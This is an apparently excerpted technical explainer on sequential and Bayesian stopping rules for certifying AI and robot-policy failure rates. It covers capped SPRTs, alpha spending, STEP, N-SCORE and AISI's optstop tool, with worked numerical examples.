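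The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of runs. Its selection rule uses the tested model's output on every question in the pool, so the model has to answer all 68,221 questions in SST-2 before sampling begins. This suits an evaluator whose main expense is human judgment, but not one who pays for long agent runs. The method also assumes that each question has one fixed result, so it does not account for variation between repeated runs.

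### A simulation of the false-pass rate

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses a simulation to check whether a software implementation of the betting test delivers the promised error rate. The test certifies agents that succeed more than 80% of the time, with a false-pass limit of 5%. The simulated agents succeeded exactly 80% of the time, so every certificate was false. For each of six stakes, from 10% to 99% of the capital, the simulation generated 8,000 series of 500 runs and checked the capital after every run. The highest false-pass rate was 4.71%. Ville's inequality proves that the 5% limit holds for all stakes, and the simulation shows that the code stayed within it at the six tested.

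In the same simulation, the average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 runs to 403.9, depending on the stake. These are times to false certificates, so they do not support the paper's conclusion that a badly chosen stake makes certification up to 28 times slower. The 99% stake has the shortest time because if it doesn't produce a certificate quickly, it almost never does. With an agent whose true success rate is 90%, this stake would usually lose almost all its capital. A 50% stake would certify that agent after about 82 runs on average, and a 10% stake after about 256.

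In another check, the software certified an agent after 14 runs, then recorded 340 consecutive failures without withdrawing the certificate. This is consistent with the guarantee, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold. But an evaluator should withdraw the certificate after so many failures, since they suggest that the system has changed.

### What the guarantee covers

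The hypothesis in the running example is that every run has at least a 5% chance of failing, given all earlier results. This chance can vary, say from 5% on one run to 20% on the next, and can depend on what happened before. As long as it never falls below 5%, the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever issuing a certificate.

Reaching 20 is therefore evidence only that the chance of failure was below 5% on at least some of the runs. To conclude that the failure rate p is below 5%, the evaluator also needs the chance of failure to be the same on every run. The evaluator can ensure this by drawing a new task independently from the stated distribution for each run and leaving the system unchanged. Otherwise, a system could fail 1% of the time in the first 200 runs and 9% in the next 200. It would probably be certified before the change, even though its average failure rate over all 400 runs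 would be 5%.

The guarantee can also fail when the failure rate is 5% only on average. Suppose a faulty server makes every run fail on 5% of days, and no run fails on the other days. The overall failure rate is 5%, but an evaluator who does all the runs on one day has a 95% chance of certifying the system. After one clean run, that day's remaining runs have no chance of failing, so the hypothesis behind the bets is false. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a similar counterexample in which one coin toss decides every result.

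The evaluator also has to fix each bet before seeing the outcome, and then count every outcome. Leaving out a single failure makes the capital five times what it should be. An evaluator willing to leave out one failure has an 11% chance of certifying a system that fails 5% of the time by run 74. Switching to easier tasks after a few failures also breaks the guarantee, unless the evaluator corrects for the selection as CELEUS does.

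Ramdas and colleagues warn that "e-hacking" can replace p-hacking if researchers try many betting strategies on the same data and report the most profitable. Suppose that after every run the evaluator reports the capital from whichever fixed stake would have done best so far. They would certify a system at run 59 if it had no failures, at run 113 if it had one, and at run 151 if it had two. The false-pass probability would exceed the 5% limit at run 113 and reach 6.4% at run 151. An evaluator who wants to benefit from several strategies can instead divide the capital among them before the first run.

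## What changes when the number of runs is capped?

A sequential test can use up its budget before it reaches a verdict. After 153 runs, the SPRT is still inconclusive in 11% of tests on a 1% system and 7% of tests on a 5% system, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat these cases.

### Three ways to end an unfinished test

When the money runs out at run 153, the systems without a verdict have three, four or five failures. The evaluator can refuse to certify them, which counts an unresolved test as a fail. Alternatively, the evaluator can pass the systems whose results are more probable at a 1% failure rate than at 5%, which means passing those with three failures and failing the rest. The evaluator can also find more money and continue testing.

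| What the evaluator does at run 153 | False passes (5% system) | False fails (1% system) |
|---|---|---|
| Count unresolved as fail | 4.5% | 16.3% |
| Force a verdict | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| Continue with the same boundaries until the test ends | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Do 28 more runs, then apply the ordinary 95% bound | 6.5% | 6.7% |

Counting a test that is still unresolved at the cap as a fail cannot increase false passes. But it also fails good systems that would have passed with more runs, which raises the false fail rate well above the 10% limit.

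Forcing a verdict at the cap breaks the limit on false passes. Wald worked out how much a forced verdict can add to each error rate. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) follows his derivation and looks for a final observation late enough to keep both error rates small.

Continuing with the same boundaries is sound because it completes the original test. An unresolved system with a 1% failure rate needs about 75 more runs on average. Changing the rule at the same time would invalidate the test, because the ordinary bound allows four failures in 181 runs only if the evaluator planned 181 runs from the start.

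Counting unresolved tests as fails works if the cap is high enough. In this test, a system can pass only at runs 71, 111, 151, 191, 231 and so on. The chances that a system with a 1% failure rate has passed by those runs are 49%, 72%, 84%, 89% and 92%, respectively. Raising the cap from 151 to 190 therefore doesn't improve a good system's chance of passing. At a cap of 231, the false pass rate is 4.9% and the false fail rate is 8.3%, both within the test's limits.

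### Calculating a capped test exactly

These figures need no simulation or large-sample approximation. While a test is running, all that matters about its history is the number of runs n and the number of failures k. Let P(n, k) be the probability that the test reaches run n with k failures and has not stopped earlier. Then

P(n, k) = (1 − p) × P(n − 1, k) + p × P(n − 1, k − 1),

where the right-hand side includes only pairs at which the test continues.

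For a system with a 5% failure rate, the first two runs produce no failures with probability 90.25%, one failure with probability 9.5%, and two failures with probability 0.25%. Two failures in two runs cross the fail boundary, so the evaluator counts that 0.25% as failed tests and stops tracking them. Tests with no failures by run 71 make up 2.6% of the original total, and the evaluator counts them as passes. By run 153, 2.0% of tests are unresolved with three failures, 3.5% with four and 1.3% with five. Forcing a verdict passes the tests with three failures, which raises false passes from 4.5% to 6.5%.

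Repeating the calculation with p at 1% gives the false-fail probability. Adding up the probabilities that the test reaches each run, from the first to the cap, gives the average number of runs. With a cap of 153 there are fewer than 1,000 pairs to track, so a spreadsheet is enough. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) computes the same quantities by working backward from the last run, and states that the method should work for any test of pass-or-fail data with a capped number of runs.

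### Stopping a fixed plan early

The fixed plan of 153 runs always reaches a verdict. Stopping at the fourth failure lowers the average for a system with a 5% failure rate to about 79 runs. This is an example of curtailment, which means ending a test as soon as the remaining runs cannot change the verdict. A system with a 1% failure rate still averages about 149 runs, because a pass becomes certain only after 150 clean runs.

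Clinical researchers often use a coarser version, Richard Simon's two-stage design. *Positioning imatinib for pulmonary arterial hypertension* compares it with a single-stage design for a drug trial. The smallest suitable single-stage trial has 32 participants, while the Simon design can stop after 13 if too few have responded. Like curtailment at the fourth failure, the Simon design saves effort mainly on treatments that don't work.

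To save runs on good systems, the evaluator has to stop before a pass is certain. Statisticians call this stochastic curtailment, and Law, Grayling and Mander (2020) use it in a design for cancer trials in *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes*. In the running example, the evaluator could certify a system as soon as its record would give even a system with a 5% failure rate a 90% chance of finishing the 153 runs with at most three failures. A system that never failed would then pass at run 118 instead of run 150.

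This slightly raises the rate of false passes. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) cites a 1982 result by Lan and colleagues that this rate is at most alpha divided by the required chance. Here the limit is 4.9% / 0.9, or 5.5%, so the evaluator would have to start from a slightly stricter plan.

### What a known cap does to an anytime-valid test

An anytime-valid test allows stopping at any point, but when the cap is known, it detects effects less often than the best fixed test. In Koning and van Meer's example with 100 normally distributed measurements, the best fixed test detects the effect 91% of the time. A running likelihood ratio with an anytime-valid threshold detects it 79% of the time, even if the researcher knows the exact size of the effect beforehand, and 47% of the time if the size has to be learned from the data.

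The running example shows a similar gap. By run 153, a bet on a 1% failure rate has certified 84% of systems that fail at that rate, compared with 93% for the fixed plan. The bet's false-pass rate by then is only 4.1%, although 5% is permitted, because the remaining 0.9 percentage points are reserved for later runs that the cap rules out.

Koning and van Meer show how to avoid this loss. The evaluator starts with any fixed plan and, after each run, computes the probability that a 5% system with the same record would go on to pass. This probability starts at 4.9% and ends at 100% or 0%, matching the fixed plan's verdict. In between, it is a valid measure of evidence at any stopping time. Anytime validity is "free" in the sense that adding it doesn't change the fixed plan's final verdict.

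However, it does not make the test shorter. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when both hypotheses are single values, no anytime-valid test has a better chance of success by a deadline than the best fixed test of that length. An anytime-valid test that matches the fixed test never stops before the deadline if the data are normally distributed, and rarely stops until close to the deadline if the data are pass-or-fail. In the running example, this implies that no test can meet both error limits with fewer than about 145 runs.

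Clerico and colleagues therefore suggest giving each success a value that declines with time, and choosing bets that maximize the expected value. These bets are more aggressive than the usual ones. In the running example, the evaluator would bet on a failure rate below 1%. If the value declined on a timescale shorter than about 40 runs, the bets would be so aggressive that some systems with a 1% failure rate would never pass, however long the test continued.

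Without a cap, an anytime-valid test can outperform a fixed test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment where a fixed test needs 2,676 observations to reach 95% power. Applied once at that point, the anytime-valid test has 73% power. If the experimenter instead checks it continuously and keeps collecting data until it detects the effect, it always does so eventually and needs 1,806 observations on average.

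### Planned looks and alpha spending

In a group sequential test, the evaluator fixes a maximum sample size and checks the results a planned number of times, a compromise between checking once at the end and checking after every run. The thresholds are stricter than for a single check, so that the overall type I error rate stays within alpha. Medical statisticians developed these tests for clinical trials, where a monitoring committee meets only a few times.

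The best-known schemes differ in how strict the stopping threshold is at each look. Pocock's scheme, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to the ordinary one. The table gives the p-value needed to stop at each look in a two-sided test with five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%.

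| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

*The Betel Nut Intervention Trial (BENIT)*, a study of a program to help people stop chewing betel nut, used the O'Brien-Fleming scheme. Its results did not reach the threshold at the first look, with 30 participants per group, or at the second, with 59, so the trial continued to the third. Pocock's scheme gives a better chance of stopping early, but a p-value of 0.03 at the last look would be significant under O'Brien-Fleming and not under Pocock.

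Both schemes assume that the evaluator knows the number and spacing of the looks. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 by treating alpha as a budget. The evaluator chooses a function that gives the share of alpha they may have spent by the time a fraction t of the maximum sample is in. At each look, they set the threshold so that the total false-pass probability so far stays within that amount. For an alpha of 5%, the usual functions are

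- Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)
- O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Halfway through the runs, the Pocock type has released 3.1 percentage points of the allowed false-positive rate, and the O'Brien-Fleming type has released 0.6. With either type, the evaluator can move or add looks as long as the reason is unrelated to the results.

For low failure rates, the evaluator should compute the error spending with exact probabilities, because the normal approximation behind the standard thresholds is poor there. For example, a plan with two looks might pass a system if its first 78 runs are clean or if it has at most three failures in 160 runs, and fail it at the fourth failure. A system with a 5% failure rate passes at the first look with probability 1.8% and at the second with probability 3.1%, for a total just under 5%. A system with a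 1% failure rate passes 93% of the time, and testing it takes about 120 runs on average, compared with 149 for the curtailed fixed plan. The early look adds seven runs to the maximum. Moving it to run 70 would raise the maximum from 160 to 168.

Stopping early for any reason is safe in such a plan. An evaluator who stops after the first look has used only 1.8% of the 5.0% false-pass probability that the plan allows. Adding a look after the last planned one is not safe, because none of that allowance remains. If a system has four failures at run 160 and the evaluator adds 21 runs because the ordinary bound tolerates four failures in 181, the false-pass probability rises from 5.0% to 6.7%.

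### Group sequential tests on a leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues applied Pocock's method to the published answers of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The full benchmark had 14,400 examples. Stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to 2.5 points on either side of the score saved 80% of the examples. Their diminishing-returns rule saved 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision.

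These savings come mostly from accepting a wider interval. An evaluator who knew that 2.5 points would be precise enough could have planned a smaller fixed sample. The sequential method helps because nobody knows beforehand how much a given model's scores will vary.

The case for sequential testing is stronger when comparing models, since the size of the gap between them determines how many examples are needed. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the models were more than two points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark without separating them. Overall, the method separated 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%.

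That comparison favors the sequential method, which could use up to 14,400 examples, twelve times as many as the fixed sample. The gap of 21 percentage points therefore does not show that sequential testing gets more information from each example. Arviv and colleagues note that their fixed-sample analysis is more powerful per example. A fixed test on all 14,400 would probably have separated at least as many pairs, but it would have used far more examples on the easy ones. The advantage of the sequential method is that it uses few examples on easy pairs and more on hard ones, and shows the user which pairs it could not separate.

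Arviv and colleagues' method lets a user stop for any reason and keep the guarantee, up to the last planned look. The user must set the number of looks in advance. The method also relies on the normal approximation, so an evaluator should not use it unchanged to certify a failure rate of a few percent.

### STEP: a test built for a small cap

Robot researchers face tighter caps than most AI evaluators because someone has to reset the scene after every trial, and they often run only 10 to 60 trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP for this setting. It compares the success rates of two policies, which are the programs that control a robot. A false positive means declaring the new policy better when it is not.

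Before the first trial, the evaluator fixes the false-positive limit and the maximum number of trials per policy. STEP divides the limit equally among the trials. With a limit of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowed false-positive risk, and any unused amount carries over to later trials.

The software then decides, for each trial number in turn, at which combinations of successes to stop. It first computes how likely each combination is if the policies are equally good, using the same kind of recursion as for a capped SPRT. Since the true shared success rate is unknown, it repeats this for about 100 possible values. Next, it solves a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, to stop at as many combinations as possible while keeping the false-positive probability so far within the budget released so far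 for every shared success rate. The program may also assign a combination a chance of stopping between 0 and 1. The software does all this before the experiment, so the evaluator only has to look up each result.

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with an anytime-valid test and with Tze Leung Lai's method, which has a cap but relies on the normal approximation. They simulated 45 pairs of success rates, from 5% against 15% to 85% against 95%, with 5,000 series per pair and a cap of 500. All three methods stayed within the 5% limit, and STEP came closest to using all of it. Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test after every trial exceeded the limit. When the rates were 10 points apart, the anytime-valid test had clearly lower power than the others. Lai's method was slow when both rates were close to 0 or 1.

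The next table shows results on real and simulated robots. The numbers are trials per policy before a verdict.

| Task | Success rates | Cap | Anytime-valid | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (real), two conditions | 59% and 68% | 100 | none | none | none |
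| Put a carrot on a plate (real), two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | none | none | none |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 417 | 225 |

When one policy is far better, the choice of test hardly matters. The tests differ most on the cube-stacking task, StackCube, whose low success rates also make it the closest to the running example. STEP needed 225 trials, against 329 for the anytime-valid test and 417 for Lai's method. An SPRT given both success rates in advance would have stopped at 135. Each row comes from a single series of trials, so differences of a few trials mean little, but the StackCube result agrees with the pattern in the 45 simulated cases.

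Setting the cap too high adds few trials when the gap is large. On the towel task, raising STEP's cap from 50 to 500 moved its stopping point only from trial 19 to trial 23. An evaluator who is unsure of the budget can therefore set a high cap.

Both carrot comparisons were still undecided at the cap of 100 trials. One compared the same policy with more and with fewer distracting objects on the counter, and the other compared two policies. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if the observed rates were the true ones, even an SPRT designed using those rates would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of reaching a decision. The cap was therefore too low to settle either comparison, even with a better test.

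Dividing the budget equally is convenient, but Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions may do better. In the running example with a cap of 153, equal spending lets a system pass at run 73 with no failures, at run 112 with one and at run 142 with two. Too little of the budget then remains to pass a system with three. A system with a 1% failure rate passes 85% of the time, short of the required 90%. An evaluator with a tight cap should save more of the budget for the end.

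### Partial credit

A robot that completes five of six steps and one that never moves both score zero on a pass-or-fail scale. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to any score between 0 and 1 with N-SCORE, a successor to STEP that uses a betting test with a cap. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE multiplies the capital by 1 plus the stake times the difference between the two scores. It declares the new policy better when the capital reaches 1/alpha.

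STEP is still faster than N-SCORE on pass-or-fail data. In simulations with 35 pairs of success rates and a cap of 1,000 trials, STEP needed 95 trials on average and N-SCORE needed 118, with nearly equal power. Snyder and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the allowed false-positive rate that betting tests leave unused.

Partial-credit scores more than make up for this. Snyder and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which graders had awarded partial credit on five simulated and five real tasks. On the simulated tasks, STEP with pass-or-fail scores needed 1,280 of the 2,000 available trials, while N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598. On the real robots, STEP needed 376 of 500 trials and N-SCORE needed 286. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials per policy, while STEP had not reached one after 50. An older betting test with partial credit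 performed about as well as N-SCORE, needing 604 simulated and 260 real trials, so most of the reduction in trials comes from the partial-credit scores.

Partial credit measures average progress, which can rise even if the system fails outright just as often. An evaluator certifying a bound on the failure rate therefore still has to count failures.

### What to do with an unresolved result

If a test ends unresolved, the evaluator should report that, along with the number of runs and failures. Systems with a failure rate of 2% or 3% are the most likely to end a test this way, so an unresolved result does not show that the system is unacceptable. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, lists escalating the case and abstaining as legitimate outcomes, alongside accepting and rejecting. For a safety threshold, escalation could mean a larger test or release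 with restrictions.

An evaluator who has to stop early can still use the completed runs. Koning and van Meer show that the probability of an eventual pass, computed for a system at the unacceptable failure rate, can serve as the alpha of a follow-up test. Suppose an evaluator following the 153-run plan runs out of money at run 100 with two failures. A system that fails 5% of the time would then have a 25% chance of passing, since the plan allows one more failure in the remaining 53 runs. A second team may therefore use any new test with a false-pass probability of up to 25%, such as 28 clean runs, and the overall false-pass probability stays within 5%. Starting again would take 59 clean runs.

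The shorter test fails good systems more often. A system with a 1% failure rate completes 28 clean runs 75% of the time, but it would have gone on to pass the original plan 90% of the time. The second team also has to choose its test before seeing any new results. After four failures in the 153-run plan, a system can no longer pass, so no alpha is left for a follow-up test.

### Which test suits which cap

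The table compares tests that limit the chance of a false pass to 5% and certify a system with a 1% failure rate at least 90% of the time. In the first two tests, the evaluator stops at the fourth failure.

| Maximum runs | Test | Chance that a 1% system passes | Average runs at 1% | Average runs at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Curtailed fixed plan | 93% | 149 | 79 |
| 160 | Two looks, at runs 78 and 160 | 93% | 120 | 78 |
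| 231 | SPRT, unresolved counts as fail | 92% | 103 | 61 |
| None | Bet on a 1% failure rate | Almost 100% | 122 | Until the evaluator gives up |

If the budget covers only 153 runs, the curtailed fixed plan is the best choice, because an early chance to pass would use up false-pass probability needed for the decision at the last run. With a few more runs, an early chance to pass becomes worthwhile. With a cap of 231, the SPRT uses the fewest runs on average, which matters most to an evaluator who tests many systems and can use the runs saved on one test for another. The betting test suits an evaluator who doesn't know the cap or expects it to change.

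## Does a Bayesian evaluator need to care why the test stopped?

The betting test lets an evaluator stop for any reason because its guarantee covers every stopping time. Many Bayesian statisticians claim the same freedom on different grounds. They calculate the probability that this system's failure rate is below 5% given the observed results, rather than how often a procedure would certify an unacceptable system, and they hold that the reason for stopping doesn't affect that probability.

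### Why the stopping rule cancels out

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate before the first run. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior at each possible rate multiplied by the probability of the results at that rate, rescaled so that the total is 1. The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior because after k failures in n runs the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which makes all rates between 0% and 100% equally probable.

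Suppose an evaluator with the uniform prior stops after 92 runs with one failure. The probability of this record is p × (1 − p)^91, times the probability that the evaluator continued after each of the first 91 runs and stopped after the 92nd. Those decisions may depend on the results, the remaining budget or the evaluator's mood, but given these, they don't depend on p. The second factor is therefore the same for every p and cancels when the posterior is rescaled. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* gives a similar explanation, that a stopping rule makes some data more likely but does so under both hypotheses.

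The posterior is Beta(2, 92) in every case, which gives a 95.0% probability that the failure rate is below 5%. But the p-value depends on the plan. It is 5.2% if the evaluator always intended to do 92 runs, and 7.8% if they would also have certified the system after 58 clean runs.

This is the stopping rule principle. Edwards, Lindman and Savage recommended it to psychologists in 1963, writing that it is "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". The principle doesn't apply when the stop itself provides information about p. If an engineer halts the test because she has seen the model fail elsewhere, or a token budget cuts off a run that was probably failing, the evaluator has to treat the stop as data.

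### Stopping at 95%

Suppose the evaluator now checks the posterior after every run and certifies the system once the probability that the rate is below 5% reaches 95%. With the uniform prior, this happens one run earlier than under the four-look rule.

| Certified at run | Failures | 5% systems certified so far | 1% systems certified so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 5.1% | 56% |
| 92 | 1 | 7.8% | 79% |
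| 123 | 2 | 9.7% | 90% |
| 152 | 3 | 11.0% | 95% |

A system that fails exactly 5% of the time passes in 11.0% of evaluations, and with no limit on runs it is certain to pass eventually. The posterior is still correct. If 100,000 systems had failure rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, matching the prior, the rule would certify about 3,030 of them by run 152. About 150 of those would have a failure rate of 5% or more, which is 4.9% of the certificates and consistent with the stated 95% posterior probability.

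Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Most unacceptable systems in this imaginary population fail 20%, 50% or 80% of the time and have almost no chance of passing. Those with failure rates just above 5% pass quite often, but they are too rare to change the average much.

### Calibrated on average, or limited at every rate

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, defends the principle by using simulations to check calibration, the first kind of correctness. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Among the experiments whose posterior odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The posterior odds still matched the actual ones when Rouder instead sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until 25 observations.

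Another simulation stopped each experiment as soon as an ordinary p-value fell below 5%. About 11.5% of the experiments with no effect stopped this way, more than twice the nominal rate, but the posterior odds stayed accurate. Rouder concludes that critics judge Bayesian results by a frequentist standard, which is how often a procedure errs when a given hypothesis is true. He recommends optional stopping, preferably with the protocol stated before data collection.

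At a 1959 forum recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. He argued that if someone deliberately samples until the results are far enough from a hypothesis, a reader who doesn't know that will be misled.

Savage's reply at the same forum recalled an older argument that the plan of a sequential experiment is only the experimenter's intention, which can't change what the data mean. Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, answers that a stopping rule changes what the experiment can produce. Under an open-ended rule that stops only on a favorable result, no unfavorable result is possible, so the system has not faced a real test. She also cites a concession by the Bayesians Berger and Wolpert that an experimenter who samples until a 95%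 interval excludes zero can lead a Bayesian to believe the true value isn't zero, even when it is zero. Berger and Wolpert reply that this is misleading only from a frequentist viewpoint.

In the running example, their reply amounts to saying that the prior gives no weight to a system at exactly 5%. That is reasonable for a researcher forming an opinion, but a certificate is a promise to other people, and developers choose which systems to submit. If developers learn that borderline systems often pass, they have reason to submit more of them, and the evaluator's prior then no longer describes the systems submitted.

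### When the prior does not describe the systems

The 95% posterior can be badly wrong in such a case. In the earlier population, 90 of every 100 systems fail 5% of the time and the other ten fail 1%. By run 152 the rule certifies about 10 of the 90 and 9.5 of the ten. About half of these certificates are wrong, although each was issued at a posterior probability of at least 95% that the system is acceptable.

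de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, make this objection in general. They accept Rouder's mathematics, but point out that his simulations draw the true effects from the prior. Researchers usually pick a default prior for convenience, and few would claim that nature draws effects from it. de Heide and Grünwald therefore ask for "strong calibration", in which the stated odds are right at each fixed value of the effect.

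Their example is a test of whether a new fertilizer changes the height of wheat from its usual one meter. They fixed the new height at 1.3 meters instead of drawing it from the prior. With ten observations, the stated odds were only slightly off. When they sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1, or until 25 observations, the odds stated at an early stop were much too high on average. Optional stopping makes a result more sensitive to a poor prior, which matters even to someone who accepts the stopping rule principle.

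Some default priors violate the principle. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for pass-or-fail data, is Beta(½, ½) when the number of runs is fixed, but it changes if the evaluator plans to stop after a fixed number of failures. If the only failure comes on run 92, an evaluator who planned 92 runs calculates a 97.6% probability that the failure rate is below 5%. With the same results, an evaluator who planned to stop at the first failure calculates 99.1%.

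An earlier version of the paper, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), suggests a way to check whether people believe such a prior. Under Beta(½, ½), a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% is about ten times as probable as a rate between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believes this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. The two researchers proposed this bet to several Bayesians who used the prior for testing, and most declined.

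The choice of prior greatly affects certification. With a Beta(½, ½) prior, a system passes after 38 clean runs instead of 58, and a system with a 5% failure rate has a 14% chance of completing 38 runs without a failure.

### Bayes factors that satisfy both sides

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which either hypothesis may allow several failure rates. The evaluator averages the likelihood over those rates, weighted by the prior. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

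When the hypothesis to be ruled out is a single failure rate, such as exactly 5%, the Bayes factor against it is an e-process because it is a mixture of bets that are fair at that rate. A system that fails 5% of the time therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 20. If the other hypothesis covers only rates below 5%, the same limit holds for every system that fails more than 5% of the time.

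The same Bayes factor is calibrated. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 systems with a 1% failure rate and 1,000 with a 5% failure rate, and certifies each system whose Bayes factor reaches 20. Nearly all of the first group and about 49 of the second eventually pass, a ratio of about 20 to 1, which matches the threshold. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, write that a researcher who waits for evidence in favor of a false alternative will probably wait in vain. That holds here, since about 95% of the second group never pass. Under the posterior rule with the uniform prior, however, the whole second group eventually passes.

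A threshold on the posterior probability behaves differently because the posterior combines the evidence with the prior odds. In the next table, every system fails either 1% or 5% of the time, and the evaluator certifies at a posterior probability of 95%.

| Prior probability that the system is at 1% | Bayes factor needed | Clean runs needed | Limit on false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 125 | 0.6% |
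| 50% | 19 | 72 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 19 | 47% |

If the prior is right, at least 95% of certificates are correct in every row. But if a developer persuades the evaluator that 90% of such systems are good, the number of clean runs needed for a certificate falls from 72 to 19, and a system with a 5% failure rate then passes at least 38% of the time.

Averaging over all the unacceptable rates causes a different problem. Under the uniform prior, the odds against a failure rate below 5% are 19 to 1, so a posterior of 95% requires a Bayes factor of 361. If this Bayes factor were an e-process, a system with a 5% failure rate would reach 361 less than 0.3% of the time, but it does so 5.1% of the time by run 58. The Bayes factor's denominator averages over many systems with failure rates far above 5%, which lowers the average probability of 58 clean runs to 0.09%. A clean record therefore looks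 like much stronger evidence against a 5% failure rate than it is.

de Heide and Grünwald show that some Bayes factors do keep their error limit when the hypothesis covers many values, but only under special conditions. In the running example the evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the alternative with exactly 5%, the hardest unacceptable rate to rule out. With a uniform prior on rates between 0% and 5% as the alternative, a system needs 88 clean runs to reach a Bayes factor of 20. That is 15 more than a fixed bet on 1% requires, and 30 more than the posterior rule.

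### How optstop works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its paper on optstop in August 2026. Pilditch gives the stopping rule principle as a key reason for the Bayesian design.

In the hierarchical statistical model, each test item has its own success rate, and these rates vary around a group average. The software estimates the average and the spread together on a log-odds scale, so the estimate for an item with few runs also uses results from the other items. The default prior centers the group average on 50% and places most of the probability between 5% and 95%.

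By default, the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with 97% posterior probability, is narrow enough when it is less than five percentage points wide. To check whether the interval has almost stopped shrinking, the software fits a line through its most recent widths and tests whether the line is nearly flat. The software applies both rules to repetitions of one item and to the whole combination of model and task.

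Pilditch's nine validation settings combined three types of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 items repeated ten times, or about 2,000 trials. The full evaluation ran every time, and the software recorded where it would have stopped. Savings ranged from 57% to 97% overall, from 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores, and from 93% to 97% for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. In a pooled analysis, the average change in score was 0.03 percentage points.

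These savings depend on the original plan being generous, and Pilditch expects smaller savings when there are fewer items or repetitions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* advises evaluators to try the software first on completed evaluations, then alongside a full run, and only then to let it stop a live evaluation.

Optstop's safeguard against stopping too early on weak models played no part in the nine settings, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. In a separate simulation of a model with a 0.65% success rate, optstop stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. That simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%.

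The method also assumes that the order of results within a group carries no information, so evaluators need to present items in random order. AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, can shuffle items but doesn't by default. Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover decisions about single items, because the software adjusts each item's prior based on the results. He argues that the effect of this adjustment fades quickly and that the group-level decisions, which matter most, use a fixed prior.

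### From a description to a certificate

The validation supports using optstop to describe a model's average score on a given set of items. It doesn't show how often the software would help certify an unacceptable system. Pilditch distinguishes stopping for precision, which suits description, from stopping on evidence for one hypothesis over another, which suits choosing between them. An interval five percentage points wide around a failure rate of 4% or 5% includes rates on both sides of the limit, so a precise result can still fail to show whether the system meets it.

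The interval also describes only the average success rate over the items tested, whereas a certificate needs to cover p, which includes the chance of drawing a harder or easier task. This probably explains most of the low coverage in Pilditch's simulation, where 94% intervals contained the true rate about 80% of the time. Variation between items and variation between runs contributed equally to the error there, so a 94% interval that accounts only for variation between runs would contain the true population rate about 82% of the time.

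To certify systems with optstop's intervals, an evaluator would have to fix a pass rule, such as requiring the interval's upper limit to be below 5%, and simulate the whole procedure at a true failure rate of 5%. The simulation would have to cover different spreads of failures across items, since a rule that works when every item fails 5% of the time may not work when a few items always fail.

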